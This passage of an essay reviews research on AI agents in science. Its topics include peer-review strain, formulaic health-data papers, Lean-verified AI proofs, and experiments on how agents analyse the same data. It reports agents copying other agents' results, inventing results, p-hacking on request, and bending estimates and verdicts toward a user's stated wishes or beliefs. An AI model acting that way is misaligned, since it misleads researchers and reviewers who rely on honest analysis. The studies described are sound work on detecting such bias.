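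In Achim's mathematical model of peer review, researchers know how good their own work is, but the journal editor sees only how ambitious it looks. As long as ambitious work is hard to produce, weaker researchers struggle to imitate stronger ones. When AI makes it easy, the editor must either demand still more ambitious papers, which take longer to review, or stop distinguishing between strong and weak researchers. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak papers, find reviewing less worthwhile and do less of it. Past a certain point, making papers easier to produce no longer increases the amount of verified knowledge and can reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions.

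This result depends on editors being unable to see a paper's quality. If they could, making papers easier to produce would not reduce verified knowledge in the model, and could increase it. Some evidence suggests that quality has become harder to judge. Achim cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues in which polished writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without language models, but a lower chance for papers written with their help.

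The history that Narayanan and Kapoor describe does not show that publishing more slowed progress. Discoveries may instead have become harder to make, in which case science needs more research effort. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the added difficulty explains all of the slowdown, because new tools and fields keep creating easy problems.

Another objection, from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the essay discusses the language models of July 2025, while AI leaders make predictions about much more capable systems. A later result in mathematics supports this objection somewhat. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about ten thousand of its agents had taken 88 hours to produce a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Writing the proof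 in Lean and checking it took only another 17 hours. But when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote their paper later that month, independent experts had not finished reviewing the 166-page report and had neither confirmed nor refuted the result. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic that scientific institutions will catch up in the long run.

### Mass-produced papers from public health data

NHANES, the survey in Fa and Culjak's demonstration, has also become a popular source for formulaic papers. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 such papers, each linking a single factor to a health condition. Journals published about four a year between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

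Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers reporting 28 significant associations. None of the papers adjusted for the hypotheses tested in the others. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction that sets a stricter bar when researchers test many hypotheses, and only 13 of the associations remained significant. A link between depression and vitamin D was among those that did not, as its p-value rose from 0.032 to 0.153.

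An association that loses significance may still be real. But the correction counted only the 28 published associations, and researchers may have tried many others that they never reported. Some papers also appeared to use the data selectively. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available survey years. Two of these examined the measure's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020.

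The same pattern appears in other datasets. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) looked at 36 health data sources and found nine with a sudden rise in publications and increasingly formulaic titles. The number of papers using these nine sources rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted.

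Spick and colleagues did not review the papers individually, and the excess may include good research, since some sources, such as UK Biobank, had released new data. The two studies also do not establish how many of the papers AI helped to write. The rise began in 2022 and 2023, before agents could carry out whole projects, and ready-made software for extracting the data probably contributed. The studies do show that when analysis becomes easy, journals can publish thousands of extra papers of a kind that adds little.

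PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based only on NHANES unless they include additional research, according to Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. Spick and colleagues recall that genetics also once had a flood of implausible results, and dealt with it by setting much stricter significance thresholds, registering studies in advance and pooling many studies in its analyses. In the formula above, a stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate, so a field can raise the share of true findings without slowing research down.

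### What could narrow the gap

Better agents might choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. If three in ten of the hypotheses they test are true, instead of one in ten, the share of positive findings that are true rises from 64% to 87%. But if hidden searching raises the false-positive rate to 30%, four in ten of the hypotheses would have to be true just to bring that share back to 64%. The laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's suggestions are promising, but far too few to show an improvement of that size.

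Reanalysis can also do more than Fa and Culjak's contrast with software suggests. Suchak and colleagues cast doubt on 15 published associations without collecting any new data. Existing data can sometimes also help separate causes from correlations. Mendelian randomization, for example, compares people whose genes give them higher or lower levels of something such as vitamin D. Depression cannot change the genes a person inherited, so this method makes it much easier to rule out depression as the cause of low vitamin D. *Is There Proof of Extraskeletal Benefits From Vitamin D Supplementation* reports that a study of this kind reached the same conclusion as VITAL-DEP, that vitamin D does not prevent depression. The method has its own assumptions, and Suchak and colleagues note that it too has produced a flood of formulaic papers.

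Agents can also find faults in their own work. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 test problems in optimisation. A later agent found that the program checking the certificates had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents fixed the program, withdrew the claim and eventually certified results for 203 problems. Fa and Culjak want agents to spend their effort on trying to refute claims, since this now takes as little effort as producing analyses that support them. They object to treating a claim as established once it has survived reanalysis of the same data.

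Outsiders can only try to reproduce a result if they have the necessary materials. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems, most of them for computational work. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but for only 38% had they released the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result.

Fa and Culjak expect the problem to be short-term, because agents with access to automated laboratories will design and run their own experiments. Some early systems already do this. Ding and colleagues mention a mobile robot that searched without human direction for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive chemical reactions, and A-Lab, which made dozens of inorganic compounds, although critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. Automated experiments narrow the gap only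 if their measurements are sound, and some questions will still take a long time to answer. A robot could have prepared the vitamin D capsules for VITAL-DEP, but the researchers would still have had to wait five years to see who became depressed.

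## The case that people will rely on findings they do not understand

Retesting can weed out false findings, but it doesn't explain why a finding is true. Suppose an agent suggests combining two old drugs, and large trials show that the combination slows a disease. Doctors can rely on that result, but if nobody knows why the combination works, they will struggle to predict which patients it might harm or to decide what to try when it fails. This problem would remain even if agents never made a mistake.

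### Three illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to "produce more but understand less". They distinguish three kinds of illusions of understanding, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

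People often mistake knowledge they have access to for their own, as part of what is called the illusion of explanatory depth. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon said they understood it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about how it worked. Students who answered test questions with AI help also overestimated what they knew. Similarly, a scientist whose model predicts an outcome with 97% accuracy might feel that they know why the outcome occurs, even though the model may work nothing like the process that produced the data.

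The illusion of exploratory breadth affects whole fields. When a tool makes some questions easier to answer, researchers move towards them and may come to think that these are all the questions worth testing. Similarly, when social scientists began running studies online, questionnaires became more common than direct measurements of behaviour because they are easy to put on a website. With AI, a large number of new results could hide the fact that researchers are asking a narrower range of questions.

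An AI tool reflects its training data and its developers' decisions. People under the illusion of objectivity believe that it has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. Messeri and Crockett point out that building a model involves dozens or even hundreds of judgements, which users no longer see once the model produces a number. Someone who would ask a colleague why they left out certain patients may not think to ask an agent the same question.

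These experiments did not test scientists working with agents, which could not yet carry out whole studies when Messeri and Crockett wrote their paper. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that the illusion of explanatory depth is much older than AI. They see little risk when researchers use AI for tasks they could do themselves, such as writing routine code. But a field could still narrow even if every user was competent, because AI makes some kinds of research much more productive than others.

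### Do researchers who use AI study fewer topics?

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), looked for this narrowing in 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model classified 310,957 of the papers (0.75%) as using AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

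Using AI was associated with a more successful career. Scientists who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of n papers at points p₁ to pₙ, with average c, they defined the "knowledge extent" as the distance from c to the farthest paper:

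max ‖pᵢ − c‖

This distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on each other's results. AI papers tended to concentrate in areas with plenty of data.

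Hao and colleagues caution that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, although the career advantages remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. Their measurement also does not establish that science is narrowing. Papers that share any method probably resemble each other more than papers in general do, and a field that gains AI papers still covers as many topics as before unless researchers abandon other topics to write them.

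The study provides little evidence about agents in particular, because most of the AI papers used older techniques, such as image classifiers, and the language model could not detect AI use that wasn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. But agents could strengthen the pull towards questions with plenty of data, since most can reanalyse a dataset far more easily than they can collect a new one. The rush of formulaic papers based on NHANES is an example of that pull.

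### A correct proof that people cannot yet read

Understanding and reliability are easier to separate in mathematics, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct if it is written in a language such as Lean. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI, Claude.

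Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules, so it should catch an error even on line nine million. A small program called the kernel does this checking, and a bug in it could in principle let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and similar programs.

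The Lean community therefore did not rely on the kernel alone when it certified the proof on November 21. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent programs checked the proof, some written in different programming languages. Two of these programs, including one by Breitner, come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

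In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London shows why people must still check the formal statement of a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean uses numbers that include zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would never accept a proof of it. But if a mistake made the statement easier to prove and still true, Lean would accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

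The statement can also be hard to check. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check. Experts had already vetted its statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

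None of these checks explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge did not publish a written paper. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he first said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the real figure was 60,000. Reading 60,000 pages at 20 pages a day would take more than eight years.

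*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects early reactions to the proof. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted that mathematicians would probably accept it before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected it to stand, but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that extracting the ideas would take years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) listed three new results by how "digested" they were and put this proof last.

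In earlier formal proofs, mathematicians usually understood the argument before it was formalized. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of work. They started from a proof written by people. Mathematicians had also known a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades when Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for it in 11 days. In both cases, specialists could already explain the argument, and the computer made it more certain that the argument was correct.

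Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its proof. They had already shown that many other results follow from it, and those results are now established too. But they also value hard problems for the ideas people develop while working on them. In September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might arrive in a form that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". He wrote that the answer itself would make little difference to weather forecasting or other practical uses of the equations.

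A proof that people can read can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

Mathematicians know that they do not yet understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they are hardly under an illusion of understanding. Such an illusion is more likely when an agent analyses data, because it can produce a fluent paper that seems to explain everything. Interpretive statements were the least accurate kind in Kosmos's reports, yet they are the most likely to make readers feel that they understand a result.

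### Checking arguments about the world

In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) tried to use Lean outside mathematics. In their system, an agent proposes a mathematical model and its assumptions, then writes a Lean proof that the answer follows from them. A scientist reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, then approves or rejects them.

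Two agents each solved four small problems, such as estimating how many fish live in a lake and predicting how fast a cup of coffee cools. The proofs were up to 428 lines long, but the scientist never had to read more than 97 lines. For both agents, the fish question required the most reading. It was also the most open-ended, because the answer depended on assumptions about which species were present and how often a survey would detect them.

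Real studies would usually leave more for a person to judge. In the vitamin D example, a computer could confirm that a regression coefficient follows from the survey data and the chosen model, but not that the model should adjust for body mass index. Analytical choices like this can change a study's conclusion. They would be among the assumptions, which Medvedev and colleagues agree a person must judge.

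### Lost skill and unclear responsibility

If agents do the work, people may lose the skills they need to judge assumptions. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an article in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, lists the loss of skill and of entry-level research jobs among the risks. These risks are connected, because junior researchers often learn what a sensible result looks like by cleaning data and running analyses that go wrong. An agent can now apply a method the researcher has never heard of, and the researcher then has no experience to judge the result by.

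Hao and colleagues found that teams behind AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The number of established scientists differed less, at 3.58 and 4.01. The AI teams may be smaller only because computational projects need fewer people. Junior scientists who used AI were more likely than others to later lead projects, so the figures don't show that AI harmed their training.

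The Hastings Center article also warns of "responsibility gaps". Suppose an agent excludes patients who stopped taking a drug early, and this hides a side effect. The scientist doesn't notice, and the company that built the agent knows nothing about the study. Journals can hold a named author responsible for the whole paper, but the author can't explain a decision they didn't know about. Another risk, according to the article, is that people will lose the insight and courage to challenge AI, as a junior analyst who noticed the missing patients might have done.

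### Scientists already rely on things they cannot check

One reply is that scientists have never understood everything they use. Few biologists could explain every step a sequencing machine takes to read DNA, and few economists have read the code of their statistical software. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, says he believes mathematical results that a computer has verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Messeri and Crockett also accept that relying on other people's expertise lets everyone know far more than they could alone.

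The comparison to instruments works well for the programs that check Lean proofs. They do the same narrow task every time, and people can check several independent versions against each other. A sequencing machine is similar because a laboratory can test it on DNA with a known sequence. An agent that performs a routine, well-tested analysis also comes close to being an instrument.

When an agent has to exercise judgement, good results on past problems are weaker evidence about the next one, because each new dataset calls for different decisions. A human colleague exercises judgement too, but usually understands the work and can answer for it. No one understands every part of a large physics experiment, but each part normally has someone who understands it. When an agent designs and runs an analysis that nobody reads, there may be no such person. People can ask the agent for an explanation,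 but a convincing one can create the illusion of understanding that Messeri and Crockett describe.

Human colleagues differ in their training and habits, so one may catch what another misses. When researchers rely on a few widely used models, each model's blind spots can affect the work of thousands of people at once. Messeri and Crockett compare this to planting a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease.

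People can benefit from findings they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Understanding matters most when someone applies a finding beyond the conditions in which researchers tested it. In the VITAL-DEP trial, vitamin D did not prevent depression in people aged 50 or older, but a doctor treating teenagers would need some idea of how vitamin D might affect mood to judge whether the result applies to them.

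## Do agents reach different conclusions from the same data, and can users steer them?

Agents given identical data and instructions choose different analyses and sometimes reach opposite conclusions. So far, they have not shown the uniformity that might result from thousands of researchers using the same few models. A user can make one conclusion much more likely by asking for it, but experiments have produced conflicting results on whether merely stating a belief has a similar effect.

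### How 150 agents analysed one market

Gao and Xiao repeated the finance project by Menkveld and colleagues with different data and with AI agents instead of people. Their 150 agents tested six hypotheses, such as whether trading volume had changed, using trades and price quotes from 2015 to 2024 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. All the agents used Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's models write and run code. Each agent worked in isolation because some agents in trial runs had found and copied other agents' results.

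The agents' estimates differed for all six hypotheses. For four of them, the nonstandard error, or spread between agents' estimates, was more than three times the standard error of a typical agent's estimate. Sometimes a single choice accounted for most of the disagreement. For example, 95% of the variance in estimates of the change in trading volume came from whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. The median estimate was a rise of 6.1% a year in dollars and a fall of 4.6% a year in shares. Both can be correct, because fewer shares changed hands but each cost more. Still, a paper that reported only one of them as the change in "trading volume" could easily mislead its readers.

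The disagreement about market efficiency had no single main cause. Many agents judged how predictable prices were by the correlation between successive movements. Some kept the sign of this correlation and others used only its size, a difference a reader could easily overlook. Keeping the sign gave a median change of −0.6% a year, while using only the size gave +1.6%.

Gao and Xiao then tested whether review would bring the agents' estimates closer together. Two AI reviewers criticised each report, and the agent that wrote it revised it. In response, 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but the spread of estimates changed by less than 11% for each of the six hypotheses. Overall, 28% of the estimates moved towards the median and 36% away from it.

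In the last stage, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again. Among agents that adopted the same kind of measure, the spread of their estimates often shrank by 80% to 99%. Most agents that had used correlations to measure efficiency switched to the measure in the top reports, which compares price variation over short and long intervals.

Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. The results for volume support that explanation, because 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. A good argument for either measure should have moved agents mainly in one direction. The human teams in the project by Menkveld and colleagues also converged after seeing highly rated papers, so agents may not be unusual. But anyone who saw only the agents' final reports could mistake their agreement for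 independent confirmation.

### Are agents too alike or too varied?

*AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) compares an agent's estimates more directly with those of the 164 human teams. The researchers ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model 158 times on the original six hypotheses. The trading data were confidential, so the agent saw only a description of them and wrote code that the researchers ran on their own computers.

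For five of the six hypotheses, the agents' estimates varied less than the human teams'. On market efficiency, for instance, the 10th and 90th percentiles were 7.5 percentage points apart for the agents and 27.3 for the human teams. The exception was the share of clients' trades made through market orders, which execute at the best available price. On that hypothesis, the percentiles were 120 points apart for the agents and 2.5 for the human teams.

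The agents varied less mainly because they made fewer distinct choices. Most fitted a straight-line trend, while the human teams were more evenly divided among several ways of measuring change. The agents also rarely removed extreme values or excluded the opening and closing periods of the trading day. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices.

The agents' median estimate differed noticeably from the human median on most of the more complicated hypotheses, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth. Huang and colleagues call these differences "AI errors" but acknowledge that some of the human choices may have been wrong instead.

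Gao and Xiao found a similar gap in the methods the agents tried. All 150 agents fitted a trend over time, and none used the average relative change from one period to the next, a measure that 58% of the human teams in the original project had used. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged this.

Agents running on different models also tended to choose different methods. To measure efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 used correlations, while all those running on its Opus 4.6 compared variation over short and long intervals. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent of Claude Code, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. Someone who used only Codex would have seen near agreement that volume was falling, and might not have realised that this agreement depended on the model's tendency to measure volume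 in shares.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, took a more favourable view of AI agents. They gave Breznau and colleagues' immigration data to Claude Code and Codex, ran each 20 times, and compared the results with those of 20 randomly chosen human teams. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, about three times as many as Codex or the human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

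The agents fitted more models but did not vary every choice. All of Claude Code's plans and 19 of Codex's 20 used only 17 to 22 rich welfare states. A fifth of the human teams included Eastern Europe, and others used every available country. The human teams' models included 32 analytical choices that never appeared in either agent's.

Claude Code also put the number of immigrants already living in a country and the number arriving into the same model, which none of the human teams in the comparison did. The aim was to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. Codex usually entered them separately, as the human teams did, because the two numbers are closely related and their effects may be hard to tell apart in one model.

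Agents can differ enough to leave room for selective reporting and still share a habit that stays hidden however many of them a user runs. For example, if the effect of immigration were different in Eastern Europe, the human teams would have been much more likely than the agents to notice.

Using several models and giving detailed instructions both help. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method from the study of red cards in football and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, so the choices the team had left unstated mattered little.

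Alizadeh and colleagues had the agents reproduce 72 published estimates from an earlier study of immigration and welfare. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched the direction and statistical significance of 69% of the estimates, and Codex matched 78%. They rarely matched the exact numbers until they had the original code. The original paper left out several choices, such as how to sort different countries' school qualifications into three levels, and the agents made these choices in different but defensible ways.

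### What happens when a user asks for a result

Bertran and colleagues ran the largest steering experiment so far, using four language models and three datasets. One dataset was the football data. Another came from a randomised trial of whether AI assistance makes programmers slower. The third came from American election surveys and was used to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that better match their political label. All agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity, so they could not disagree simply because they were answering different questions.

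Each agent also received one of five personas, short texts that set its attitude before it started. One was neutral, one had the agent expect the hypothesis to be false, and one had it expect the hypothesis to be true. The other two asked the agent to search for supporting results, and one of these openly encouraged p-hacking.

Bertran and colleagues carried out 4,946 runs and had another agent audit the full log of each, because in early trials some agents had invented results or recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The audit passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. Results still differed among these runs, and estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive.

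Agents with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than those with the sceptical one. The difference was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for the programming trial, with football in between.

The audit reduced but did not eliminate this gap. It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs in which the persona asked for supporting results, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. So an auditor with access to the log can catch much of the deliberate searching, while a journal reviewer who sees only the paper has less evidence to judge from.

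The figures of 34 and 66 points compare a sceptical agent with one openly encouraged to p-hack, so they are little help in estimating how an honest user's opinion affects the results. The difference between agents that expected the hypothesis to be true and those that expected it to be false was modest. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that explicit requests can lead agents to inflate their estimates, while milder framing shifts them only modestly.

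### When the conclusion changes but the numbers do not

Alizadeh and colleagues found that a request can change an agent's conclusion without much effect on its estimates. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 2 of 20 runs that immigration reduces support for social policies. When the instructions asked it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to that hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20. For Codex, the number of runs reaching that conclusion rose only from 3 to 5.

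Yet the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of its estimates still gave no clear evidence of an effect. The change was in how it drew a single conclusion from dozens of estimates.

With neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as accepting the hypothesis only if at least four of six measures of public support showed a significant negative effect. When the agent was told to favour the hypothesis, only eight of 20 plans had a rule, and at least ten of the 12 runs without one ended in support of the hypothesis. The agent set or applied a looser standard in three runs, but more often it did not commit to any standard.

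A careful reader could catch this by comparing the verdict with the full set of estimates, if the paper included them. Someone who read only the summary would miss it, and so would anyone who tested agents by checking only their numbers.

None of these experiments can show whether steering made the agents less accurate, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for welfare. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The merger gradually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three of six departments and had no effect in the others, so the true average effect was about 4.2% by the end.

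Allen and Peterson gave the data to 14 models, using three versions of the request. In one, they asked whether mergers raise prices. In the other two, they said that the user wanted to show that mergers do, or do not, raise prices. They also used a second dataset that presented the hospitals as shops, and collected 2,160 responses in total.

The models that were most accurate with neutral wording were often the easiest to steer. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to show no increase. The data and the question were the same, so the lower estimates were less accurate.

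Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model can analyse the data in more ways and is better at inferring what the user wants. This is plausible, but the 14 models differed in many other ways, including in their training. A model might also treat a user's wish to show something as an instruction to argue for it. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Codex used the newer GPT-5.5 and hardly changed its verdicts, which suggests that capable models are not always easy to steer.

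### When stating a belief is enough

Miao and colleagues tested a subtler kind of steering, in which the persona stated a belief but did not ask for a particular result. They chose four questions that researchers disagree on: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

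For each question, 20 agents received one belief and 20 received an opposing one, for a total of 160 runs. On immigration, for example, half the agents were given the view that immigration laws should be much tougher and that immigration undermines support for welfare, while the other half were given the opposite views. All the agents had the same data and model, and were told to analyse the data rigorously.

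Each agent worked in ten rounds. In each round, it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 analyses as its main finding.

The agents' findings tended to match their beliefs on all four questions. For immigration, Miao and colleagues measured the change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 2.0 percentage points, which is 72% of the 2.8-point difference between human researchers with opposing views on immigration.

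The average z-statistics of the two groups of agents were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human researchers. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 usually count as significant. The agents' opposing findings therefore looked far more certain than those of people who disagreed by a similar amount.

Miao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the immigration figures shuffled among countries and survey years. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported effects that differed by 0.8 points, or 40% of the gap in the real data. Since the shuffled data contained no real effect, this part of the disagreement must have come from how the agents analysed the data.

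They also repeated the immigration experiment twice, once with Codex and once requiring the agents to use preset measures of immigration and welfare support. Similar gaps appeared both times.

### How a belief enters the analysis

The agents' logs contained all 100 analyses, so Miao and colleagues could see when the bias appeared. After the first round, the two groups' results were almost identical on every question, but they diverged as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next.

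For example, two agents found nearly the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent opposed to immigration took this as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support. The agent in favour of immigration suspected that other differences between countries had caused the association, and planned to compare each country with itself over time instead. Either response could appear in a good paper. The problem is that each agent looked harder for faults in a result it did not expect.

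The agents' choice of immigration measure shows the same tendency. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country usually gave negative estimates, while those that used the number arriving gave positive ones more often. The odds of using arrivals were 2.2 times as high for agents that favoured immigration as for agents that opposed it.

The agents' final choices added to the gap. On all four questions, the analysis an agent reported was closer to its belief than the average of the ten it had fitted in the last round. Both the search and the final choice contributed substantially to the bias, so making only one of them neutral would not remove it.

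Most of the finished analyses passed review. A separate AI reviewer judged that 137 of the 160 (86%) had no major methodological error, and the results above include only those that passed. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also rated each of 40 analyses, without knowing that agents had produced them. At least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs.

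These pass rates are for analyses that were probably better than the originals, because another agent had checked them before the review and corrected how some of them calculated uncertainty. The human reviewers also often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

The reviewers saw a summary of one analysis and had to judge whether it was defensible. In most cases it probably was, so the pass rates don't mean that they did a poor job. They couldn't tell from the summary that the agent had rejected 99 other analyses. To detect that, they would need the log or a way to compare the reported result with the range of defensible ones. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for making that comparison.

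### Why the experiments disagree about beliefs

Miao and colleagues found that giving agents a stated belief was enough to produce opposing findings. Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect, and Alizadeh and colleagues, who used much the same immigration data as Miao and colleagues, could not detect one. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, it supported the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs, compared with 2 without the stated belief. Codex supported it in 4 runs, compared with 3.

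The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this:

| | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | Hypothesis probably true or probably false | One belief or none | Two opposing beliefs |
| Analyses per run | No set number, within 60 minutes or 250 messages | No set number; on average 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex with neutral instructions | 100, in ten rounds |
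| Who chose the final result | The agent | The agent, which reported many estimates and one verdict | The agent, which picked one analysis out of 100 |
| Reminders of the belief | None after the start | None after the start | Before every round |
| Main outcome | Verdicts and p-values | Estimates and verdicts | Estimates |

The size of the gap probably depends on how many analyses the agents try. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, it was close to zero after ten analyses and grew as the agents tried more. Bertran and colleagues' agents could also try several, but they could stop once they had a reasonable answer.

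An agent's reported result depends on both how many analyses it tries and how it chooses among them. Suppose the results of different analyses are independent and follow a bell curve. If an agent always reports the most favourable result, that result will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean after 10 analyses and 2.5 after 100. If it picks one at random, the reported result will on average equal the mean, however many analyses it tried. Real analyses overlap and the agents did not always pick the extreme, so the actual shifts should be smaller.

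But the number of analyses cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Code fitted dozens of models per run in Alizadeh and colleagues' study and its estimates hardly changed. Those agents had to write a plan before they began, which left them less room to change their analyses as results came in. They also reported many estimates instead of picking one.

Miao and colleagues also reminded each agent of its perspective before every round, and the personas encouraged agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. This is a stronger treatment than a single statement of belief at the start, and may resemble a long working session in which a researcher keeps mentioning what they expect to find.

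Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. Two groups of agents can have different average estimates and still reach similar verdicts if most of the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold between "supported" and "not supported". Bertran and colleagues looked mainly at verdicts and p-values, which can hide such a difference.

Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment was also small. For Claude Code, the rise from 2 to 5 runs out of 20 is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +38, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a large one.

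The evidence fits the idea that a belief does the most harm when an agent runs many analyses, sees the results as it goes and then picks one to report. Many researchers would use an agent this way. However, no experiment has yet varied these conditions separately.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive study would use the same data and models throughout and change one condition at a time. Researchers would give the agents a belief in favour of the hypothesis, a belief against it, or no belief, and would state any belief either once or before every round. The agents would run 10 or 100 analyses, and would either plan them all in advance or adapt them to the results. These conditions make at most 24 combinations.

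About 100 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 25% in the share of runs reaching a given verdict. At Miao and colleagues' price of $1.68 for a run of 100 analyses, all 2,400 runs would cost at most about $4,000 for each model and dataset.

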